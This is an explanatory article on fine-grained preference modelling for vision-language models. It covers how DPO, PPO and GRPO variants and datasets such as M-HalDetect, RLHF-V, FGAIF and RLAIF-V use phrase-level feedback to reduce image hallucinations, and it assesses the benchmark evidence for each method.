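# Fine-grained preference modelling for vision-language models

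## Preference learning for models that describe images

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts, inspect medical scans and describe a scene to someone who cannot see it. The models often hallucinate, meaning that they describe things the image does not show, such as a fork beside a plate when there is no fork.

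Preference learning is one of the main treatments. A judge (a person, or another model standing in for one) compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes answers like the better one more probable. Usually the judge gives one verdict for the whole answer. Fine-grained preference modelling instead uses verdicts on single words, phrases or parts of the image. Many of these methods change only one term in a standard formula.

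### The parts of a vision-language model

Most current models consist of an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them, the design that Vo (2026) sets out in *From Pixels to Prompts*. The encoder turns pixels into a list of vectors. Typically it cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It then runs the list through a transformer, the type of network that language models also use, so that each vector contains some information about the rest of the image. With 16 by 16 patches, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 vectors.

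The connector converts these vectors into the form the language model takes as input for words. The simplest connector is one or two layers that bring each image vector to the length of a word vector. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) also describes connectors that reduce the image to a smaller set of vectors, and others that insert extra layers into the language model itself. The connector is much smaller than the encoder or the language model. In Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, it has about 0.08 billion parameters, compared with 1.9 billion and 7.7 billion respectively.

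The language model then writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Let $v$ be the image, $x$ the text of the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ an answer of $T$ tokens. The model, written $\pi$, gives this answer the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x, v) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, which is why a verdict on a whole answer can be divided among its words at all. The formula also shows where trouble can start. Each factor depends on the image and on the preceding words, and nothing obliges the image to carry much of the weight.

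Developers usually start with an existing encoder and an existing language model. Yin and colleagues describe three stages of training that follow. The first, pre-training, uses captioned images and often updates only the connector. The second, instruction tuning, uses example requests and answers. Preference learning belongs to the third stage, alignment tuning.

### Hallucination and how researchers measure it

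*Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) sorts hallucinations into objects that are not in the image, wrong attributes of objects that are (a blue cup described as red), and wrong relations between objects (a cup described as on the table when it is on the floor).

CHAIR, the oldest of the common measures, covers only objects. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues built it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human labels and captions, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A program searches a caption for 80 kinds of object and their synonyms, then checks each object it finds against the labels and human captions. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are wrong, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one wrong object. The matching is crude. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination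 Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that if a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, "people" counts as a hallucination. CHAIR also passes a caption that describes two people when the image shows only one.

CHAIR scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, an open model, first for a short caption and then for a brief description. The descriptions were about 40% longer than the captions, and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half the questions name objects that are present, and the rest name absent objects chosen at random, by how common they are overall, or by how often they appear with the objects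 in the picture.

A gain of about one point on POPE is now weak evidence that a model has improved. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the benchmark's 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. With the corrected labels, one model fell from first place to tenth among 17. Many of the models also already scored above 90% on both kinds of question.

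*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 1,004 images labelled with objects, attributes and relations, and combines free descriptions with yes-or-no questions. Its most useful addition is coverage, the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions. Without it, a model can improve its CHAIR score by saying less. In the AMBER tests, 4.6% of the objects GPT-4V named were wrong, the lowest share of any model. It covered 67.1% of the objects present, but 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one wrong object. Qwen-VL made such errors in only 23.6% of its descriptions, but its coverage was 49.4%.

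The best-supported explanation for why models hallucinate is that the language model adds objects typical of the scene. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a caption that adds a fork to a plate of broccoli. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from text alone, then compared the mistakes of captioning systems with both models' predictions. The text-only model predicted "fork", and systems that hallucinated more made mistakes closer to the text-only predictions. Li and colleagues found a matching pattern in four later models. Between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO, and in photographs with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

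Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Verifiers*, offer another explanation. They argue that the internal representations of the encoder and the language model fit together badly because the two were trained separately. Wang and colleagues propose further causes: errors in the training data, detail that the encoder loses, and attention that drifts away from the image as the model writes.

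Training a model to raise a score can also make it hallucinate more. Rohrbach and colleagues compared ordinary training with reinforcement learning that directly raised CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones. For one system, reinforcement learning raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

### Turning comparisons into training

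The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, one of which the judge has marked as better. To learn from pairs, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which each answer has a hidden score and the gap between two scores sets the odds that a judge prefers one to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, v) = \frac{\exp r(x,v,y_w)}{\exp r(x,v,y_w) + \exp r(x,v,y_l)}$$

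Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r$ is the hidden score and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The right-hand side equals $\sigma(r(x,v,y_w) - r(x,v,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The probability that $y_w$ is preferred is 50% when the two scores are equal, about 73% when $y_w$ scores 1 higher, and about 95% when it scores 3 higher. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this probability.

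A reward model estimates $r$. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe, developers take the instruction-tuned model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights $\phi$ until the Bradley-Terry formula gives high probability to the judges' actual choices. The result, $r_\phi$, stands in for the judge. The model in training, called the policy, then has to maximise

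$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,v,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x,v)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,v)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over answers that the policy writes, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. Without it the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

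**PPO.** The classic way to pursue this objective is proximal policy optimization, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for robots and video games. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_t$ runs over the tokens of freshly sampled answers. The advantage $A_t$ sets how strongly to raise (if positive) or lower (if negative) the probability of token $t$. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ commonly 0.2, and taking the minimum removes any gain from a larger step. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average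 normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the step.

For language models, developers subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token. They also need a value model, a network that estimates the remaining reward from a partial answer. The advantage is how much the actual reward exceeds that estimate. A value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of memory and compute.

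**DPO.** Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,v)\exp(r(x,v,y)/\beta)$. Solved for the reward, this gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the gap between two rewards counts, so the prompt term drops out. What remains is a loss to minimise over preference pairs, known as direct preference optimization:

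$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x,v)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x,v)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are as before, except that $\mathbb{E}$ now averages over the pairs in the dataset. The loss pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, most strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

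**GRPO.** *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model, kept reinforcement learning but dropped the value model. In group relative policy optimization the policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model or a rule gives them rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

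where std is the standard deviation. Four captions with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The clipped PPO objective then applies $\hat{A}_i$ to every token of answer $i$, and the KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the objective. Because an answer's advantage depends entirely on its neighbours, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing.

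DPO also differs from PPO and GRPO in the source of its training answers. It uses a fixed dataset, normally pairs that an earlier version of the model wrote and that judges labelled before training began, while PPO and GRPO use fresh answers from the current policy. A fixed dataset is easy to reuse, and people can label it, but as the policy changes, the pairs increasingly show mistakes it no longer makes and contain none of its new ones. Fresh answers avoid this problem, but they must be scored during training, thousands at a time, which is impractical for people. The result is then only as good as the automatic scorer. The scorer can also become outdated, and *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on new answers mixed with 10% of older data. A compromise is to run DPO in rounds and collect new pairs from the current policy before each one.

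### The credit assignment problem

In a hypothetical example, a policy writes a 60-token caption for a photograph of a woman at lunch. All but two tokens fit the picture: "fork" is wrong because she is using chopsticks, and "red" is wrong because her cup is blue. The caption scores below the average of its group, and GRPO computes an advantage of −1. Every token receives that advantage, so the update penalizes "woman", "lunch" and "window" as much as "fork" and "red". If the rest of the group had been worse, the advantage would have been positive, and the update would have made "fork" more likely. A single score for the whole caption doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which parts of an answer led to its reward or penalty.

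DPO has much the same effect. If the caption is the rejected answer in a pair, the loss lowers the sum of its 60 log-probabilities, giving each the same weight. When both answers open with identical words, the terms for those words cancel exactly, which reduces the problem somewhat. After the first difference, the terms cancel only partially.

PPO's value model can produce a different advantage for each token, but the reward for the answer is usually given at the last token, and earlier tokens get only the KL penalty. The value model therefore has to learn from final scores alone which tokens made the answer worse. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a reason why accurate token-level values are hard to learn.

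Whole-answer training can still work. Over many thousands of captions, "fork" will appear in low-scoring ones more often than "woman" does, and the mistaken updates to individual words will tend to average out. But this takes more data and makes the updates noisier, and both problems get worse with longer answers. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises the problem for models that reason over an image in many steps, where a wrong final answer gives little indication of whether the model misread the picture or drew a bad conclusion from a correct reading.

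### Smaller units of judgement

The obvious remedy is to judge something smaller than the whole answer, such as a token or a segment (a phrase, clause or sentence that gets its own judgement). Some methods also judge regions of the image, each marked by a box, a mask or a set of patches. Judging tokens or segments shows where the text is wrong, and judging regions shows which part of the image supports or contradicts the text.

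The approach comes from work on text alone. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the errors in answers to factual questions. They trained three reward models, one each for irrelevant or repetitive clauses, false sentences, and information missing from the answer as a whole. During PPO, they applied each reward at the last token of the segment it scored and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Annotators seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained one, so Wu and colleagues used clauses and sentences as their units. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers.

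The fine-grained version made fewer factual errors than PPO with a whole-answer reward. Human judges modestly preferred it overall, rating it better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in the rest. The result was clearer in a separate experiment on toxic language, which used an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. Scoring the text after every sentence reduced the toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 from scoring it only once at the end.

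Wu and colleagues also found that the rewards compete. When they removed the penalty for irrelevance, answers grew by about three quarters, mostly with text copied from the source passages. When they removed the reward for completeness, answers became shorter and left out relevant facts.

Most methods for images use only one of these judgements, whether the words match the image. One practical reason is that a single word has almost no helpfulness or tone to judge, but a program can often check it against the image. Min and colleagues point out that many steps in visual reasoning are plain claims about objects, attributes and positions. A verifier can be a program that checks such claims, a table of facts about the image, or a simple rule. But people want much more from a description than a match with the image. A caption can be right in every word and still be dull, evasive or far too short,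 and a signal that only penalises wrong words doesn't reward the policy for adding right ones.

### Three meanings of "preference as next-token prediction"

The full title of the paper by Cui and colleagues includes the phrase "preference modeling as next-token prediction", which describes at least three different ideas that researchers pursue.

Cui and colleagues treat text generation as a series of decisions. The state is the image, the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action can earn its own reward. The policy predicts tokens as usual. Preference is expressed as a separate score on individual tokens, which their method, FiSAO, takes from the model's own image encoder.

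A generative judge receives the image, the prompt and two answers, and predicts a verdict by writing a token such as "A" or "B" to name the better answer, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs a number. This approach is not inherently fine-grained, since the verdict can still apply to a whole answer.

The reward can also come from the probabilities that a model gives to the next token, without a separate verdict on the answer. Rafailov and colleagues show that in DPO, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference acts as an implicit reward. Because the probability of an answer is a product over tokens, this reward splits into one term for each token. Computing it takes very little computation, but a token's probability may have shifted because of the image or because training happened to favour a particular phrasing, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

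## Marking the wrong phrases: M-HalDetect, RLHF-V and FGAIF

The first fine-grained methods for images relied on human annotators, who went through model answers phrase by phrase. In 2023, M-HalDetect had them label the errors and RLHF-V had them rewrite the errors. By the spring of 2024, several papers, including FGAIF, had used AI models for the same work. The models trained in these papers are long out of date, but later methods still use their data and training objectives. The papers only partly answered how much of the improvement comes from training on phrases and how much from better data.

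### Ranking whole answers: LLaVA-RLHF

The baseline was LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000, or 30 cents each. Crowdworkers saw an image, a conversation and two replies. They had to pick the reply with fewer hallucinations, and consider helpfulness only if the two tied on hallucinations. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used PPO to optimise the policy against it.

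The reward model started from the same kind of model as the policy and sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations, so the policy could get high rewards for false statements. To fix this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model extra facts about the image, such as five human-written captions. They also penalized length, because models trained this way tend to write longer answers, and the extra text brought more errors. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the answers, the smaller of their two models scored 86.3 before reinforcement learning and 94.1 after.

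### Labelling phrases: M-HalDetect

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, describe each of 4,000 COCO photographs four times. Ten annotators then labelled parts of sentences in the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate, "analysis" or "unsure". "Analysis" meant interpretation that can't be checked against the image, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life, and "unsure" was for cases the annotators couldn't decide. Unmarked words counted as accurate, which saved time but probably hid a few errors.

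Gunjal and colleagues used the labels in two ways. First, they trained a classifier by replacing InstructBLIP's output layer with one that predicts a label. They computed the loss only at the last token of each segment, where the network has processed the whole segment, along with the image and the earlier text. The classifier can therefore label every segment of a description in one pass.

The classifier labelled 83.9% of segments correctly when it only had to separate inaccurate text from the rest, while a version that judged whole sentences labelled 79.2% correctly. But the segment version had an advantage, because annotators had already marked where each segment began and ended. New text has no such marks, so Gunjal and colleagues had to use sentences when selecting answers. They generated up to 64 descriptions of an image, scored every sentence with the classifier and kept the description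 with the best average, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. It leaves the model itself unchanged but takes up to 64 times as much computation per answer.

The second use was to train the model directly, with a variant of DPO. M-HalDetect has no preference pairs, only single descriptions with good and bad segments, so fine-grained DPO treats each segment as an example of its own. For a segment $s$ that follows the text $h$, the loss is

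$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta k)\big], \qquad k = \begin{cases} \ \ r & \text{if } s \text{ is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if } s \text{ is inaccurate} \end{cases}, \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, v, h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x, v, h)}$$

The loss is averaged over labelled segments. It raises the probability of accurate segments relative to the reference model and lowers that of inaccurate ones. The better of its two versions ignores segments labelled as analysis. The loss takes its form from DPO, but DPO's derivation doesn't apply, because each segment is scored alone and there is no second answer to cancel the term that depends only on the prompt.

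The two main results are a 41% reduction in hallucinations with fine-grained DPO and a 55% reduction with best-of-64 selection. Both come from human counts on 50 COCO images outside the dataset. They measure the percentage of words that are wrong, excluding analysis, rather than the percentage of wrong answers or a CHAIR score. The original model got 29% of its words wrong, compared with 17% for the trained model and 13% with best-of-64 selection.

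The 41% reduction also depends on temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The 17% was measured at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1, the trained model got 25% of its words wrong, only a little better than the original model's 29% at temperature 0.

The classifier also reduced errors in models whose descriptions it wasn't trained on. Using it to choose the best of 16 descriptions cut the share of wrong words from 19.5% to 16.6% for LLaVA, and from 52.4% to 29.3% for another open model, mPLUG-Owl. The paper reports the second reduction as 57%, but its figures give 44%.

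Penalising one segment can affect other parts of a description. In one failed variant, Gunjal and colleagues penalised analysis as well as errors, and the share of wrong words at temperature 1 rose to 42%. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. According to the researchers, training made this sentence less likely, so the model kept writing instead of stopping, with nothing accurate left to add.

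They concede that descriptions became slightly more generic and may have lost precision. A measure based on the share of wrong words can't detect that. The experiments also don't show whether segment labels work better than whole-answer labels, because the paper has no version trained on whole-answer labels.

### Rewriting phrases: RLHF-V

A label shows which words are wrong but not what the model should have written. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators replace each wrong phrase in about 1,400 answers from an open model called Muffin, leaving the rest unchanged. Each original answer and its corrected version form a preference pair. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes, and the rest covered actions and miscellaneous errors.

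The case for corrections starts from what a comparison between two separate answers contains. Yu, Yao and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the true preference, for instance that one answer reads the clock in the picture correctly. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, a feature that correlates with preferred answers but isn't why people prefer them, such as a favourite word. $Y_n$ is noise, the many ways of putting the same thing. A ranking label covers all three at once. Noise doesn't mislead the model, but it increases the number of examples needed for training. Shallow bias is more dangerous, because a model can learn to favour the word instead of the correct reading of the clock.

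Rankings are also hard to give. If one answer has the time wrong and the other mentions a chair that isn't there, annotators may reasonably disagree about which is better, and even a clear choice doesn't record the correct time. With a corrected pair, the annotator only has to find an error and fix it, and most of the noise disappears because most of the text is identical. The argument is weaker on shallow bias, because every preferred answer now has a person's phrases in place of some of the model's own, and a model could learn that difference too.

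**Dense DPO.** To make use of the corrections, RLHF-V changes how DPO scores an answer. Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens with equal weight. Dense DPO replaces the sum with a weighted average, in which $y_c$ stands for the tokens in corrected segments and $y_u$ for the unchanged ones:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, v) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

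The bars count tokens, and dividing by $N$ keeps length alone from changing an answer's score. The weight $\gamma$ is 5. In a 64-token answer with 8 tokens in corrected segments, this weight raises those tokens' share of the score from 8/64 = 12.5% to (5 × 8)/(56 + 5 × 8) = 40/96, or about 42%. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

Yu, Yao and colleagues also made two changes unrelated to preferences. They trained Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with human answers, and they stopped cropping images at random during training. Random cropping is a common way to add variety, but it can remove an object that the text still mentions. The preference training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

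Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of 300 COCO images, using ChatGPT to pick out the objects each description mentions. The share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. On MHumanEval, where people check 146 answers for errors of any type, the share with at least one error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract covers only errors about objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%.

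The model also became less likely to add objects just because they suit the scene. Yu, Yao and colleagues took the ten most common objects in each of four settings, such as kitchens and streets, and compared how often models hallucinated them in that setting and overall. The rate was 9.2 points higher in the matching setting for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.0 points higher for GPT-4V, but only 1.7 points higher for RLHF-V.

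The improvement may come partly from RLHF-V mentioning fewer objects. GPT-4V mentioned about twice as many per answer. In a comparison on AMBER in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), RLHF-V covered 46.1% of the objects present, the lowest of any model tested.

### What the dense objective adds

RLHF-V's ablation study removes one ingredient at a time. With only 146 answers in MHumanEval, it is easier to read the results as counts:

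| Training applied to Muffin | Answers with an error | Number out of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 109 |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 95 |
| VQAv2 and plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5% | 84 |
| VQAv2 and dense DPO on the corrections | 55.5% | 81 |

Of the 28 answers that training fixed, 14 came from training on the VQAv2 questions, which involve no preferences. Plain DPO on the corrected pairs accounts for another 11. The dense objective adds three, which could easily be chance, since a rate near 56% on 146 answers has a standard error of about four points. Results by type of error are also inconclusive, since plain and dense DPO tied on objects, dense DPO did better on positions, and plain DPO did better on numbers. When random cropping was allowed again, training fixed six fewer answers, twice the drop from removing the dense objective.

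Plain DPO probably does so well here because the two answers in each pair are nearly identical. In the example above, corrected tokens contribute 12.5% of one answer's score. But DPO learns from the difference between the two answers' scores, where shared words largely cancel, so the corrected phrases account for most of that difference even without extra weight.

The evidence that corrections beat rankings is stronger but incomplete. Yu, Yao and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF rankings that concern hallucination. About 200 corrections reduced the hallucination rate as much as the 2,200 rankings did. But the corrections were to Muffin's own answers, while the rankings compared answers from Sun and colleagues' model. The experiment therefore changes both the form of the feedback and the source of the answers, and the source turned out to matter a great deal.

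### AI labels in place of human ones: FGAIF

Human labels of this kind are slow to collect, and they become outdated when a new model makes different mistakes. Xiao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 preference pairs cost $4,800 with human annotators, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $600 with their own automatic pipeline. The human figure is 30 cents and a little over 20 seconds per pair. This matches what Sun and colleagues paid for simple comparisons but is almost certainly too low for rewriting two or three phrases in a 64-word answer.

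*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) uses no human annotators. ChatGPT splits each segment of an answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves, and sorts them into facts about objects, attributes and relations. "A red couch with a cat lying on it" yields two object facts (there is a couch, there is a cat), one attribute fact (the couch is red) and one relation fact (the cat is lying on the couch). LLaVA-1.5 then checks each fact against the image. For each kind of fact, a segment is marked wrong if any fact of that kind doesn't match the image, and gets a separate label if it has no facts of that kind.

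Jing and Du defend using LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier, even though it hallucinates itself, by arguing that models are more reliable when they answer a short question than when they write a long description. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested nearly the same idea in *RLAIF-V*. When an open model gave each answer an overall score, people agreed with 66.7% of the resulting preference pairs. When the same model checked each answer claim by claim, agreement rose to 96.7%.

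From 3,500 labelled examples, Jing and Du trained three reward models, one each for objects, attributes and relations. As in M-HalDetect, each model makes its prediction at the last token of a segment. During PPO the policy receives its reward at the same place:

$$r_t = -\left(w_o\, r_o^i + w_a\, r_a^i + w_r\, r_r^i\right) \quad \text{if } t \text{ is the last token of segment } i$$

Here $r_o^i$, $r_a^i$ and $r_r^i$ are the three models' hallucination scores for segment $i$, and the weights $w$ set how much each kind of error matters. Wu and colleagues had used this scheme for text, but here each of the three reward models scores one type of visual error. The PPO stage used 14,000 further examples, all with the same prompt asking for a detailed description of the image.

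The 7-billion-parameter FGAIF model did better than LLaVA-RLHF of the same size. Its CHAIR-S was 6.2%, against 7.0% for LLaVA-RLHF, and its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on POPE was 83.4, against 81.5. The largest difference was on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions from Sun and colleagues, where 36% of FGAIF's answers contained a hallucination, against 68% of LLaVA-RLHF's.

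Compared with the original LLaVA, CHAIR-S falls much further, from 22.0% to 6.2%, but very little of that drop comes from the fine-grained rewards. Jing and Du's version without reinforcement learning already has a CHAIR-S of 7.0%, presumably because FGAIF starts from the same further-tuned model as LLaVA-RLHF. FGAIF's answers are also less than a third as long as the original LLaVA's, and shorter answers contain fewer errors by CHAIR's count.

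The more useful comparison replaces the three reward models with a single one that judges whole answers, also trained on AI labels. CHAIR-S then stays at 7.0%, no better than without reinforcement learning. On MMHal-Bench, the coarse version hallucinates in 60% of answers and the fine-grained one in 36%, a difference of about 23 answers. This is stronger evidence for fine-grained rewards than anything in RLHF-V's ablation. However, the comparison changes both the size of the judged unit and the number of reward models. The MMHal-Bench results also depend on GPT-4, which judges answers using written notes about each image. Yu, Yao and colleagues found these notes too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, and used human judges instead.

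Removing one reward model at a time suggests that the object model matters most. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rises to 56% without it, compared with 45% without the attribute model and 44% without the relation model.

### Fine labels, coarse training: HSA-DPO and RLAIF-V

Two other methods from 2024 also have AI models judge small parts of an answer, but combine the judgements into something coarser before training.

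HSA-DPO, by Xiao and colleagues, automates RLHF-V's corrections. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first label a small set of sentences with the type of error, the reason and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (a major error or pure invention). An open model learns to reproduce these labels. It then finds the errors in new answers, and LLaVA-1.5 rewrites them. The severity scores enter the DPO loss as a multiplier $S$ on the rejected answer:

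$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x,v)} - S\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x,v)}\right]\right)$$

$S$ is the average severity over all the sentences in the answer, with correct sentences counting as 0. Averaging discards the location of the error. Oddly, it can also give the rejected term less weight than in plain DPO, where the multiplier is always 1. For example, a five-sentence answer with one major error gets $S = 3/5 = 0.6$.

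On Object HalBench, the share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5 to 5.3%. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached 6.7%, so most of the improvement again came from the data. When Xiao and colleagues skipped the detection step and had LLaVA rewrite answers without telling it what was wrong, the rate was 42.1%. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 47.3%.

RLAIF-V scores whole answers instead of correcting them. The policy answers the same prompt several times, a language model splits each answer into claims, and an open vision-language model turns every claim into a yes-or-no question about the image. An answer loses one point for each claim for which "no" is more probable than "yes". The policy is then trained with plain DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers, in four rounds with new answers before each. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also keep the preferred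 and rejected answers almost equal in average length, so the model can't improve its score just by learning to be brief. For LLaVA-1.5, errors on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and human-checked errors on MHumanEval fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. A 12-billion-parameter model that checked its own claims reduced its Object HalBench errors from 19.4% to 4.5%.

RLAIF-V, which shares several authors with RLHF-V, casts doubt on the earlier paper. LLaVA-1.5 had an Object HalBench hallucination rate of 28.5% when trained on RLHF-V's human corrections, and 10.1% when trained on AI feedback on its own answers to the same prompts. Replacing the preferred answers in the AI-made pairs with the human-written ones raised the rate to 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that human text introduces shallow patterns, the bias that corrections were supposed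 to exclude. They also point out that the RLHF-V data came from a few models whose errors differ from LLaVA's.

### What became of fixed-dataset training

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, offer a more general explanation, arguing that DPO learns well only from on-policy answers, meaning answers that the model had a reasonable chance of writing itself. Corrected answers are often not on-policy. The KL term behind DPO heavily penalises giving noticeable probability to an answer that the reference model would almost never write, and the penalty grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero.

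DPO can also stop learning from such a pair too early. For example, if training raises the probability of a corrected answer from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-20}$ and leaves that of the rejected answer unchanged, the log-ratio grows by 23. With $\beta = 0.5$, the pair's weight in the next update drops from 0.5 to about 0.00001. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, even though the model will still almost never write the corrected answer.

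Yang and colleagues state that a strictly off-policy answer can never be learned, but this is true only in the limit where the model gives the answer zero probability. An answer with two or three changed phrases is still mostly in the model's own words, which may be why RLHF-V worked on Muffin. Corrections to another model's answers are further from LLaVA-1.5's own wording, which would explain their poor results on that model without invoking shallow bias. The experiments in RLAIF-V can't distinguish between the two explanations.

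Yang and colleagues keep the corrections but fine-tune the model on them before DPO begins. GPT-4V revises the model's answers with as few changes as possible, and ordinary fine-tuning makes the revised answers more probable. The DPO stage still gives extra weight to sentences with errors, an idea taken from RLHF-V. On both AMBER and Object HalBench, the method trained on 4,800 examples beat an earlier one trained on 16,000.

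Training on answers from a much stronger model can make a model less accurate. Yu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V. The model began to mention many more objects, and its MHumanEval error rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, which erased its entire gain over Muffin. They concluded that the model had learned to give details it couldn't recognise in the images. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same danger and argues for preference learning on the model's current answers.

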